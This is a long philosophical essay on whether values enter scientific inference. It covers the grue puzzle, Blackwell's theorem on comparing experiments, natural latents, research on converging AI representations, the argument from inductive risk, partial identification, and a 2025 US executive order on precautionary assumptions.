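Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped the ugly duckling theorem with Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before, say, 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't determine whether to expect emeralds first examined from 2050 on to be green or blue. *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991) goes further and argues that concepts must merge with values that depend on the occasion. Yet it also holds that the historical development of science is practically unique and free of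 arbitrary choice, which would be very odd if the weights were a matter of taste.

The weights people use to judge which cases are similar might not be value judgements, and one reason is that people can learn them from evidence. *Learning What is Similar* gives the example of Barack Obama's election. A change from no black presidents among 11 since the Second World War to one among 12 seems too small to explain how much the election changed people's expectations. The paper suggests that the explanation is "second-order induction", in which people use past cases to learn which cases are similar as well as to estimate how often something happens. Presumably many Americans learned that a candidate's race was a worse guide to the result than they had assumed. Similarly, someone who wants to predict what young birds will look like as adults can learn from past cases that parentage is a better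 guide than colour. But these weights are for one kind of prediction, and colour may well be the better guide to which bird a hawk will spot.

### Which of two tests is more informative

In papers from 1951 and 1953, the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is more useful than another to everyone, whatever they want.

Suppose that a patient has one of three infections, A, B or C, and that each is equally likely. Only A is contagious, and only C responds to an antibiotic. One test shows whether the infection is A, and another shows whether it is C. A nurse must decide whether to isolate the patient, and a doctor must decide whether to prescribe the antibiotic. Each scores 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. Their average scores are:

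| | No test | Test for A | Test for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (isolate?) | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Doctor (antibiotic?) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Without a test, the nurse should leave the patient on the ward and will be right two times in three. The test for A makes the nurse right every time, so it is worth 1/3. The test for C is worth nothing. One time in three it comes back positive, and the nurse correctly doesn't isolate. Otherwise A and B are equally likely, and the nurse is right half the time whatever he does. That gives 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, the same as without a test. For the doctor, the values of the two tests are reversed.

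The hospital also cannot choose between the tests by comparing how much information they provide, because each removes about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the infection. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

A third test that named the infection would be at least as good as either of these for anyone, because whoever had its result could work out what the other two would have shown. Similarly, the test for A is at least as good as a sloppy version whose result a clerk misreports one time in ten. A person with the accurate result could always misreport it on purpose, so the sloppy version can't offer anything extra. (It would be worth about 0.23 to the nurse, compared with 0.33.)

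Blackwell proved that one test is at least as valuable as another to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and prior beliefs, exactly when someone could imitate the second test by taking the first one's results and discarding information or adding random noise. Otherwise, the second test is worth more for some decision. Neither the test for A nor the test for C can be used to imitate the other, because someone who knows only that the infection isn't A can't tell whether it is C, and the same is true in reverse. The theorem leaves out what the tests cost and assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker learns.

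A sufficient statistic reduces data without losing information about the quantity being estimated. Suppose a coin with a fixed bias lands heads in five of ten independent tosses. Someone who knows only the number of heads can shuffle five heads and five tails into a random order, and this fake record will be exactly as informative about the bias as the real one. The number of heads is therefore as good as the full record for every decision that depends only on the bias. For such decisions, a casino owner and a campaigner who wants to close the casino can both ignore the order of the tosses without losing anything. So not every reduction of data favours one set of values over another.

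Reductions that lose no information are rare, however. In the mid-1930s Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman independently proved, roughly, that only one family of models lets a statistician condense ever larger samples into a fixed handful of numbers without such a loss. Outside that family, a short summary is usually more useful for some questions than for others.

### Relevance once the question is fixed

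Defenders of value-free inference can accept all of this, because they never claimed that the facts determine which question to ask. They reply that once someone has chosen a question, relevance is an objective relation between that question and the data. On the usual definition, data are relevant to a hypothesis if learning them changes its probability, given what else is known. The order of the tosses is therefore relevant to whether the coin's chance of landing heads changes over time, regardless of anyone's politics.

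Relevance in this sense is different from usefulness. The test for A is relevant to whether the patient has C, since a positive result lowers the probability of C from 1/3 to 0 and a negative result raises it to 1/2. It was useless to the doctor only because neither result gave her a reason to do anything different. Suppose she now decides that withholding a needed antibiotic loses two points and giving a useless one loses one. Without a test, she expects to lose 2/3 of a point whether or not she gives the drug. With the test for A, she can withhold the drug from patients who have A and treat the rest, and her expected loss falls to 1/3. Her priorities have made the test useful without changing any of the probabilities.

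I think this reply mostly succeeds. But the probabilities come from a model, and the grue puzzle shows that past observations alone don't determine which model to use. Two people could agree on the question and still disagree about what an emerald dug up today implies about one dug up in 2051. They would be disagreeing about how emeralds behave, though, and they could settle it by waiting.

### Whether the world favours some summaries

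A bolder reply to Goodman is that the world itself makes some summaries better than others, so that people with very different purposes will end up using them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly, such as a coin's bias. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

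1. **Mediation.** Given the latent, neither part of the world provides any further information about the other.
2. **Redundancy.** Alice can work out the latent from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

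Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Everything the two parts have in common must pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent is something they have in common, because she can read it off either part, so Bob's must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be recoverable in this way. Bob could choose a complete description of one part as his latent, and Alice could then recover hers only if that part determines it. The same is true of the other part, so each part must determine her latent on its own.

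The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. Knowing one batch of tosses leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other. By the theorem, the coin's bias must then determine that answer to within about 0.12 bits.

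The proof doesn't depend on what Alice and Bob want. An engineer who wants to heat the gas and one who wants to cool it will both find temperature a good summary. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into parts, and Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents don't always exist. If a coin's bias drifts, the first and second halves of the record give different estimates, and redundancy fails. Temperature also doesn't help anyone who wants to find one particular molecule. It is hard to see how a poverty line could be a natural latent, since household incomes have no gap at $3.00 a day.

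### Whether AI models converge

If the structure of the world makes some summaries of data better than others, systems built for different purposes should come to sort things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and two inputs count as similar if their lists are close. Huh and colleagues argued that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will suit it.

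Huh and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether that was strong or weak agreement. They also conceded that special-purpose systems might not converge, and that researchers' wish to build humanlike AI could be causing some of the convergence.

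*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from studies in 2025. Schnaus and colleagues matched images with words without any paired examples, though only on small benchmarks. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found that agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Their lists of numbers are longer, which inflates some similarity scores, and they have more layers, so a researcher who reports the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that the captions no longer matched the images, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability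 and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

Koepke and colleagues then compared the neighbours that a vision model and a language model picked. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection. In a much larger one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both choices are reasonable, and they differ as Goodman's pilot and passengers do. The models still agreed about broad categories.

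Later work has complicated both results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all the items into a single tree by the shortest possible connections. It found that more capable models increasingly agreed on the links across the whole collection, though much less on their lengths. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculated that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little evidence of global agreement. It also showed that the shuffling correction can itself remove a trend, and that the collapse in the larger collection came at least partly from using a finer test, since the ten nearest items are closer together there. It concluded that the studies conflict because some set stricter standards than others, and that global convergence remains an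 open question.

Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models share structure but rejects the "Platonic" interpretation, partly because the events in the world that Huh and colleagues describe aren't a representation, so a representation couldn't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to take into account the tasks a system uses its representations for, which would make purposes relevant again.

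There is good evidence that very different models share coarse categories, which counts against the idea that all similarity is arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the world alone determines how features are weighted. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may partly be converging on what people find worth recording. Even perfect agreement would only be about how things are, since on the orthogonality thesis two equally intelligent systems could agree about the world and have opposite goals.

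### Whether the purpose has to be moral

The theorems prove that reduction depends on a purpose, in that a summary that discards something can be complete only for some questions, and two tests may have no ranking until someone says what they are for. They don't prove that the purpose is moral or political. In Blackwell's theorem, a person's goals appear only as a table of payoffs, and the numbers could stand for lives, money or the satisfaction of guessing right. The nurse and the doctor may have identical moral views and still want different tests because they have different jobs.

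Showing that a particular method served a political purpose therefore requires historical evidence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie looked for it in a quarrel between the statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule over tables like Fisher's smallpox example. In *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981), MacKenzie argued that Pearson insisted on a measure comparable to ordinary correlation because he was a eugenicist and wanted to compare the inheritance of mental traits with that of traits like height. Yule had no such project and was content with looser measures. Historians who dispute this account of Pearson's motives would have to use his papers and career, because the algebra of the tables is the same whatever he wanted.

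## The arguments that values enter the step from evidence to conclusion

The value-free ideal doesn't cover selection, so its critics have to show that values belong in the step from evidence to conclusion. Some argue that evidence alone doesn't settle which conclusion to draw, and that values fill the gap. Others argue that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that they can't do this without asking how bad a mistake would be.

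### Underdetermination and background assumptions

Suppose the council lowers the speed limit, and injuries on the road fall by a third the next year. The drop is good evidence that the limit worked if traffic stayed the same, but poor evidence if half the drivers switched to a parallel road. The injury count is the same in both cases, so it supports the hypothesis only with an added assumption about what else changed.

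Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the available evidence fits more than one conclusion. Longino argues that value-laden background assumptions fill this gap between evidence and conclusion. Elliott gives the example of anthropologists whose assumptions inclined them to stress hunting over gathering in human evolution, although the evidence didn't settle which mattered more.

The philosopher Kristen Intemann objected in 2005 that this shows only that values fill the gap, not that they should. A defender of the value-free ideal can say that scientists who lack evidence for an assumption ought to suspend judgement until they have some. Justin Biddle replied in 2013 that this would be highly impractical. Scientists very often face questions that evidence will one day settle but hasn't yet, and Biddle thought it better for them to rely on non-epistemic values than to stop work each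 time.

But a scientist torn between two options could just flip a coin, a response Magnus (2018) calls the randomizer reply. Nobody recommends this as a research method, but it shows that a gap in the evidence isn't by itself a reason to fill it with values. According to Brown's *For Values in Science*, Heather Douglas and Joyce Havstad answer that the coin-flipper still relies on non-epistemic values, since those values motivate such an odd procedure. This answer is weak because the motive for flipping a coin doesn't affect the result, just as a referee's concern for fairness doesn't affect how her coin lands.

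A better answer is that tossing a coin means treating the two possible mistakes alike, which seems wrong if one would poison people and the other would waste some money.

### Rudner's argument and the threshold

That thought is the basis of the argument from inductive risk, which is the most influential argument against the value-free ideal. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version. ("Qua" means "in the role of".) Rudner thought it far too weak to point out that scientists choose their problems or have human biases. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist would need values:

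1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

In Rudner's example, we would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we could accept a batch of belt buckles on much weaker evidence. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been, before testing the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

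The fourth step can be made exact. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, sets out the standard rule for rational choice, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the best total. Let *p* be the probability that a chemical is toxic. Treating a safe chemical as toxic is a false alarm, which costs *F*. Treating a toxic one as safe is a miss, which costs *M*. Correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

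- Treating the chemical as toxic has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*.
- Treating it as safe has an expected cost of *p* × *M*.

Treating the chemical as toxic has the smaller expected loss when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). So a regulator should treat the chemical as toxic when the probability that it is toxic exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss.

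Suppose two regulators accept that a chemical has a 20 per cent chance of being toxic. One thinks missing a toxic chemical is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks the reverse.

| Cost of false alarm | Cost of miss | Threshold | Expected cost of "toxic" | Expected cost of "safe" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.8 | Treat as toxic |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 7.2 | 0.2 | Treat as safe |

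The two sets of costs lead the regulators to different decisions only when the probability that the chemical is toxic is between 10 and 90 per cent. Below that range both will treat it as safe, and above it both will treat it as toxic.

Someone who cares more about misses than false alarms can still need strong evidence. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Nonepistemic Values*, propose using signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy reading is a real signal, to work out how far values should move a threshold. On this approach, the right cut-off for a test depends on how common the problem is as well as on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one chemical in 100 is toxic. The cautious regulator, for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, should still treat a chemical as toxic only if its test result is at least 11 times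 as likely to come from a toxic chemical as from a safe one. If half of all chemicals are toxic, the same values should lead her to treat it as toxic even on a result eight times as likely to come from a safe chemical as from a toxic one.

### What the values leave alone

The costs in the formula affect the threshold but not *p*. Douglas insists on this limit, and Lewens quotes her remark that "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so". A strong wish that the chemical not be toxic gives someone a reason to check carefully, but no reason to think it is safe.

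This makes the argument respectable but limits how much it proves. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2016), in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, point out that critics who use the argument assume, like the people they criticise, that social values never have a proper role in determining what the evidence is. They doubt that the argument undermines the value-free ideal while that assumption stands. A defender could say that the ideal was always about how strongly the data support a hypothesis, which Rudner did not challenge.

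The argument also gives little support to the claim that values undermine objectivity. Rudner didn't think it did, and he wanted a new account of objectivity on which scientists are precise about their value judgements instead of making them unconsciously. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, argues that these judgements pose no threat because they don't lower the thresholds that science already requires for objectivity. That fits the drug case, where ethics makes us ask for more evidence than usual. It fits the cautious regulator less well, since 10 per cent is far below any normal standard for announcing a discovery. To defend her, one has to say that she is deciding how to treat the chemical, not announcing anything about it.

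### Choices made throughout a study

Rudner wrote about the last step, when the scientist decides whether to accept the hypothesis. In 2000, Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make throughout a study, using research on whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals as her example.

One such choice is the level of statistical significance, which sets how often a test will raise a false alarm when there is no effect. With a given number of animals, fewer false alarms mean more misses. Suppose dioxin raises the cancer rate by twice the study's standard error, which measures how much chance typically distorts the result. A one-sided test that allows false alarms 5 per cent of the time will miss the effect 36 per cent of the time. At a level of 1 per cent, it will miss the effect 63 per cent of the time. Pathologists face a similar trade-off when they classify borderline tissue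 samples. Scientists who extrapolate to low doses face one too, because they can assume either that dioxin is harmless below some dose or that the risk shrinks in proportion to the dose but never disappears. If they wrongly assume a safe dose, regulators will protect the public too little, and if they wrongly assume there isn't one, industry will pay for needless precautions.

Havstad put Douglas's reasoning into a stricter form in 2022. Brown then refined it with Jacob Stegenga, who elsewhere defends the value-free ideal. Slightly shortened, their version runs like this:

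1. If scientists needn't consider the foreseeable consequences of their errors, then they aren't responsible for what they do as scientists.
2. If they aren't responsible for that, then they don't have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
3. They do have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
4. So they ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of their errors.
5. Where this means weighing non-epistemic consequences, such as illness, non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.
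6. In Douglas's cases it does mean that.
7. So in those cases non-epistemic values have a legitimate role inside science.

This version is about what scientists ought to do, so Intemann's objection to the argument from underdetermination doesn't apply to it. It is also narrower than Rudner's. For example, if nobody can foresee any practical consequences of an error about a distant galaxy, the argument doesn't cover that case.

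Brown calls the argument valid and probably sound, and reports that Havstad thinks the fifth line is the only plausible one to attack. But the first line also looks open to attack. Judges often tell jurors to decide whether the defendant is guilty without thinking about the sentence. A juror who obeys is still responsible for the verdict, and can defend herself by saying that trials go better when jurors follow this rule. Scientists could defend ignoring consequences in the same way if science goes better when they do. Whether it does is partly a factual question, which the argument as it stands doesn't settle.

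In *Inductive risk*, Dressel separates the claim that scientists *must* use non-epistemic values from the claim that they *should*. He imagines an ideal scientist who assigns probabilities perfectly and picks the option with the highest expected value. This scientist still faces uncertain choices, but could count only scientific gains and losses, such as opening a new line of research or missing an important truth. Dressel concludes that the argument doesn't show that this scientist must use moral values, at least in any way that undermines the value-free ideal. The argument gives better support to the claim that the scientist sometimes should, since it would be callous to ignore a public health disaster because it isn't a scientific loss.

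Elliott describes a related argument that starts from the aims of research. Regulators may need a method that gives decent answers quickly more than one that gives excellent answers in ten years. Climate modellers who want the best possible forecast of local rainfall may have to give up some accuracy about global temperature. A defender of the ideal can classify most of this as selection, since the modellers are choosing what to predict. One worry is that a company could name profit as its aim and interpret the data accordingly. Elliott answers partly that scientists have a duty of honesty, so they mustn't let readers think that accuracy came first if it didn't.

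### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey agreed that scientists must make value judgements if they accept hypotheses. He concluded that they shouldn't accept hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine, which a doctor might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. Suppose tests make it 98 per cent probable that the batch is free of live virus. The vet might need 95 per cent, while the doctor might need 99.9 per cent. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it misleads the vet. If the scientist reports 98 per cent, both can decide for themselves.

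The problem is worse for laws of nature. People rely on them for countless purposes, so being wrong about electromagnetism, for example, has no single set of consequences.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, and that it doesn't look much like science as we know it. Textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

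Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists report how probable a hypothesis is instead of accepting it. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98 per cent. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Critics think this leads to a regress, in which every probability needs another probability to qualify it.

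Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that the regress is harmless. In a well-run study, statisticians can put fairly tight limits on the uncertainty due to chance, so they soon reach a point where another layer of the regress would change nothing. Researchers deal with biased instruments and similar problems through control groups, blinding and replication, and adjusting a significance level wouldn't help with these. The remaining errors are ones nobody has thought of yet, and scientists can't be blamed for failing to weigh them.

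This argument is convincing when the uncertainty comes from chance, but less convincing when it comes from the choice of model. Brown points out that scientists can often estimate a probability in several reasonable ways that give different answers. If the chemical's chance of being toxic is 5 per cent under one model and 30 per cent under another, a scientist who reports only one figure has made a choice that matters to the cautious regulator.

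Havstad and Brown extend the argument to choices made earlier in a study. They argue that a study contains too many uncertain choices for scientists to hand them all over to somebody else. Ten yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 versions of the analysis. Some defenders of value-free science reply that scientists can combine all the uncertainties into the final probability. Brown answers that an early choice may have consequences of its own, which the final probability won't reflect. It is unclear how often this happens. When the only thing at stake is whether a chemical is toxic, combining the uncertainties is the right approach in principle, but scientists rarely know enough about each one to do it.

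### Belief, action and advice

Isaac Levi also defended value-free inference, but unlike Jeffrey, he thought that scientists do accept hypotheses. In Levi (1960), *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?*, and later work, he distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. People buy fire insurance because they think a fire would be much worse than paying the premium, not because they believe their houses will burn down. Similarly, the cautious regulator can restrict a chemical that has a 20 per cent chance of being toxic without believing that it is toxic. That belief would be unreasonable, since the chemical is four times as likely to be safe.

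The threshold formula is therefore a formula for action, and Levi has a strong case that moral costs don't bear on what to believe. But Brown argues that scientists also publish and advise, and that both are actions with consequences. Audi assesses Levi's criticism by asking what scientific acceptance is, which seems the right question. The criticism holds if acceptance means believing a claim, but the costs of error matter if it means telling a minister that she may rely on it.

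In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele concentrates on advice and grants that Rudner's critics had a point about his original argument. If a government asks its advisers to use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least two in three, an adviser whose estimate is vague and somewhere around that mark has to choose a word. She can't report her exact state of mind, and the stronger and weaker words risk different mistakes.

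The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can avoid inductive risk by hedging their claims enough that no reasonable doubt remains. They could say that certain data provide some evidence that a chemical might be carcinogenic, instead of saying that it is. Elliott replies that such claims are often useless to policymakers, so scientists have to weigh usefulness against the risk of error, and that how they weigh them depends on values. Brown adds that hedging is sometimes best, but that nobody can know this in advance for every case.

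The threshold formula helps show when a hedge is useless. Suppose scientists will say only that the chance of toxicity is between 5 and 40 per cent. A regulator with a threshold of 3 per cent knows enough to restrict the chemical. The same range barely helps a regulator with a threshold of 20 per cent, because the chance could be above or below it. So how much precision is worth having depends on the user's values, but scientists can often find those out by asking, without consulting their own.

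### Whether it helps for scientists to weigh consequences

The argument from inductive risk draws much of its appeal from the hope that science will do more good if scientists think about consequences. Levy (2025) challenges this hope in *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk*, arguing that individual scientists aren't well placed to weigh the consequences of error because they would have to work out what the social decision is and everything that could follow from it. Levy also warns that decisions will be skewed if scientists and policymakers both take the consequences into account.

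Suppose the best estimate is that a chemical has a 5 per cent chance of being toxic, and everyone agrees that allowing a toxic chemical is nine times as bad as banning a safe one. The threshold for a ban is then 10 per cent, so the regulator should allow the chemical. But the scientists, who also worry about missing a toxic chemical, count every borderline sample as a tumour, assume that no dose is safe, and report 12 per cent. The regulator doesn't know this, so she applies her threshold and bans the chemical. If banning a safe chemical counts as a harm of 1, then at the 5 per cent estimate the ban has an expected harm of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for allowing the chemical. Nobody wanted this result, which came about because the scientists' estimate and the regulator's threshold both allowed for the greater harm of missing a toxic chemical.

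Douglas's defenders could say that the scientists should have disclosed their adjustments. That would help, but the regulator would then have to undo them, and it would have been simpler not to make them. Levy accepts that the argument is stronger in some contexts. A natural example is an emergency in which a scientist has to tell people whether the water is safe to drink, with no regulator in between.

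### Whether values make a threshold less arbitrary

Douglas also argues that scientists should use social values to decide how much support a hypothesis needs, because evidence can show only how much it has. If they don't consult their values, she thinks, any standard they set, such as 5 per cent significance, will be arbitrary.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that the usual standards aren't arbitrary in any way that helps her case. Researchers fix them in advance and use the same ones for feminist and conservative hypotheses. Particle physicists do accept a false positive rate of about one in 3.5 million, while psychologists accept one in 20. But Uygun Tunç and Tunç attribute this difference to facts about the fields, such as their sample sizes and how many of their hypotheses tend to be true.

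The share of false discoveries in a field depends partly on how many of the hypotheses it tests are true. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses are tested at the 5 per cent level by studies that detect 80 per cent of real effects. If half the hypotheses are true, the studies will produce 400 correct discoveries and 25 false ones, so 6 per cent of the discoveries will be false. If only a tenth are true, there will be 80 correct discoveries and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent will be false. A field where few hypotheses are true therefore has a good non-moral reason to set a stricter threshold.

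*Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025) concedes that nobody can justify setting the significance threshold at exactly 0.05 instead of 0.05001. But someone who moves it to 0.09 because she cares about women's health can't justify 0.09 over 0.0901 either. The paper compares the problem to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. There is no exact number, but we can still tell a heap from a single grain. The paper bases its case for a fixed threshold on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. On this view, a result is justified by how well science's procedures control error over the long run, and a threshold that shifts with the stakes of each hypothesis would make studies harder to compare and combine.

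Uygun Tunç and Tunç are right that values don't produce precision. If someone is unsure whether a miss is eight or ten times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold lies somewhere between 9 and 11 per cent. But that range is much narrower than it would be if she had no idea how the two errors compare. Reliability alone doesn't settle the threshold either. Suppose one procedure gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time and misses 20 per cent of the time, while another gives 10 per cent of each. To say which is more reliable, we must decide how bad each error is, and counting them equally is one way of deciding. A scientist can decide this by asking what would slow down research, which is an epistemic matter. So they can keep moral values out of the threshold, but they still need some view about which errors matter more.

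### Deciding without accepting a hypothesis

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) criticises philosophers and statisticians for assuming that someone must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. This is unfair to Jeffrey, who rejected that assumption 70 years earlier. Manski's alternative is *partial identification*, which means working out the whole range of answers that the data and some credible assumptions allow.

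Missing data are the simplest case. Suppose researchers give a new treatment to a very large random sample of patients, but can follow up only 80 per cent of them, of whom 60 per cent recover. If none of the missing patients recovered, the true rate is 48 per cent, and if all of them did, it is 68 per cent. A bigger sample won't narrow this range, because it will have missing patients too. Researchers often assume that the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others, which gives a single answer of 60 per cent. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. Here, patients who feel well may stop turning up.

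Suppose the old treatment is known to cure 55 per cent, and a doctor must give every patient the same treatment. Manski recommends choosing the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*. If she picks the new treatment and its true rate is 48 per cent, she loses 7 percentage points. If she keeps the old one and the new one's true rate is 68 per cent, she loses 13. Under this rule she should switch, and she can do so without accepting that the new treatment is better.

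Manski contrasts this with ordinary hypothesis tests, which medical researchers usually set up to allow false alarms 5 per cent of the time and misses 10 to 20 per cent of the time. The theory behind the tests doesn't justify those numbers, and the tests don't account for how much patients lose from each kind of error.

His method gives defenders of value-free inference much of what they want. The researchers report a range, and the doctor supplies the values needed to choose a treatment. A doctor who wanted the best guaranteed result would keep the old treatment, because 55 per cent is better than 48, and the data can't show that her caution is wrong. Researchers must still judge which assumptions are credible, although that is a judgement about how the world works.

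### An official rule against too much precaution

In *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order signed on 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump tried to regulate this step in US federal agencies' use of science. One provision requires employees to be transparent about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. It then says that agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

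The order's main example is the North Atlantic right whale. The National Marine Fisheries Service used a worst-case projection of the whale population, which the order says the agency itself thought was very likely wrong. The agency's proposals could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery, and a federal appeals court overturned its opinion. The order also criticises agencies for using a climate scenario in which the world burns more coal than it may be able to mine.

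This is partly Levy's complaint. If an agency builds caution into a forecast, decision-makers may not realise it and may add more of their own. A rule that agencies must publish the probability of each scenario can be close to value-neutral, since fishermen and conservationists could both use the figure. Such a rule is also roughly what Jeffrey wanted.

The restriction on precaution is different because "overly precautionary" means more cautious than one ought to be, whereas "highly unlikely" describes a probability. The threshold formula shows that how cautious one ought to be depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Imagine two people who agree about every fact, including that there is a 5 per cent chance that the fishery will wipe out the whales. One thinks extinction would be 50 times as bad as needlessly closing the fishery, so her threshold is about 2 per cent and she will want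 to close it. The other thinks it would be ten times as bad, so his threshold is about 9 per cent and he will find closure overly precautionary. The order also has no matching rule against assumptions that are not precautionary enough, so it favours avoiding false alarms.

The order's rule on precaution explicitly governs what agencies may rely on in their decision-making, so it is hard to confine to the science. This weakens the defence that agencies might still be free to be cautious in the non-scientific aspects of decisions, which the order exempts. The exception for "pertinent" scenarios is broad enough to let in nearly anything, and someone has to decide what is pertinent. The order puts a senior appointee at each agency in charge of alleged violations.

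Reactions to the order mostly followed people's views of the administration. Barbati-Dajches (2025), in *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*, called it a smoke screen for a political agenda. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* welcomed it as a remedy for research that other scientists can't reproduce. A columnist in The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda* thought a later federal climate report seemed designed to meet the order's requirements, partly because the report raised concerns about precautionary assumptions.

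CEH Network's *When Certainty Becomes a Weapon* defended precaution as "a moral and practical imperative". That is more candid than the order's description of its own position, because rules for and against precaution both require a judgement about which mistakes are worse. A government is entitled to make that judgement, and may well make it better than a fisheries biologist would. But the government could require agencies to publish their probabilities, and then state separately how many needless closures it would accept to save the whales.

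## Whether more intelligence would supply the right values

A defender of pure-fact rationalism could also reply that people need values to pick out the important facts only because they aren't clever enough. A physics teacher has to tell students that the colour of a pendulum doesn't matter, but a good physicist can see this without being told. Perhaps a clever enough reasoner could likewise see what matters in everything known about poverty or speed limits.

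Philosophers who accept the orthogonality thesis think this is wrong. They hold that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, a final goal being one that somebody pursues for its own sake. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.)

### From Hume to Armstrong

The idea goes back to Hume. Separately from his complaint about inferring *ought* from *is*, he made a claim about what gets people to act. A man can work out by reasoning that his wine is poisoned, but this will stop him drinking it only if he wants to live. Hume concluded that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He even thought it wouldn't be contrary to reason to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger.

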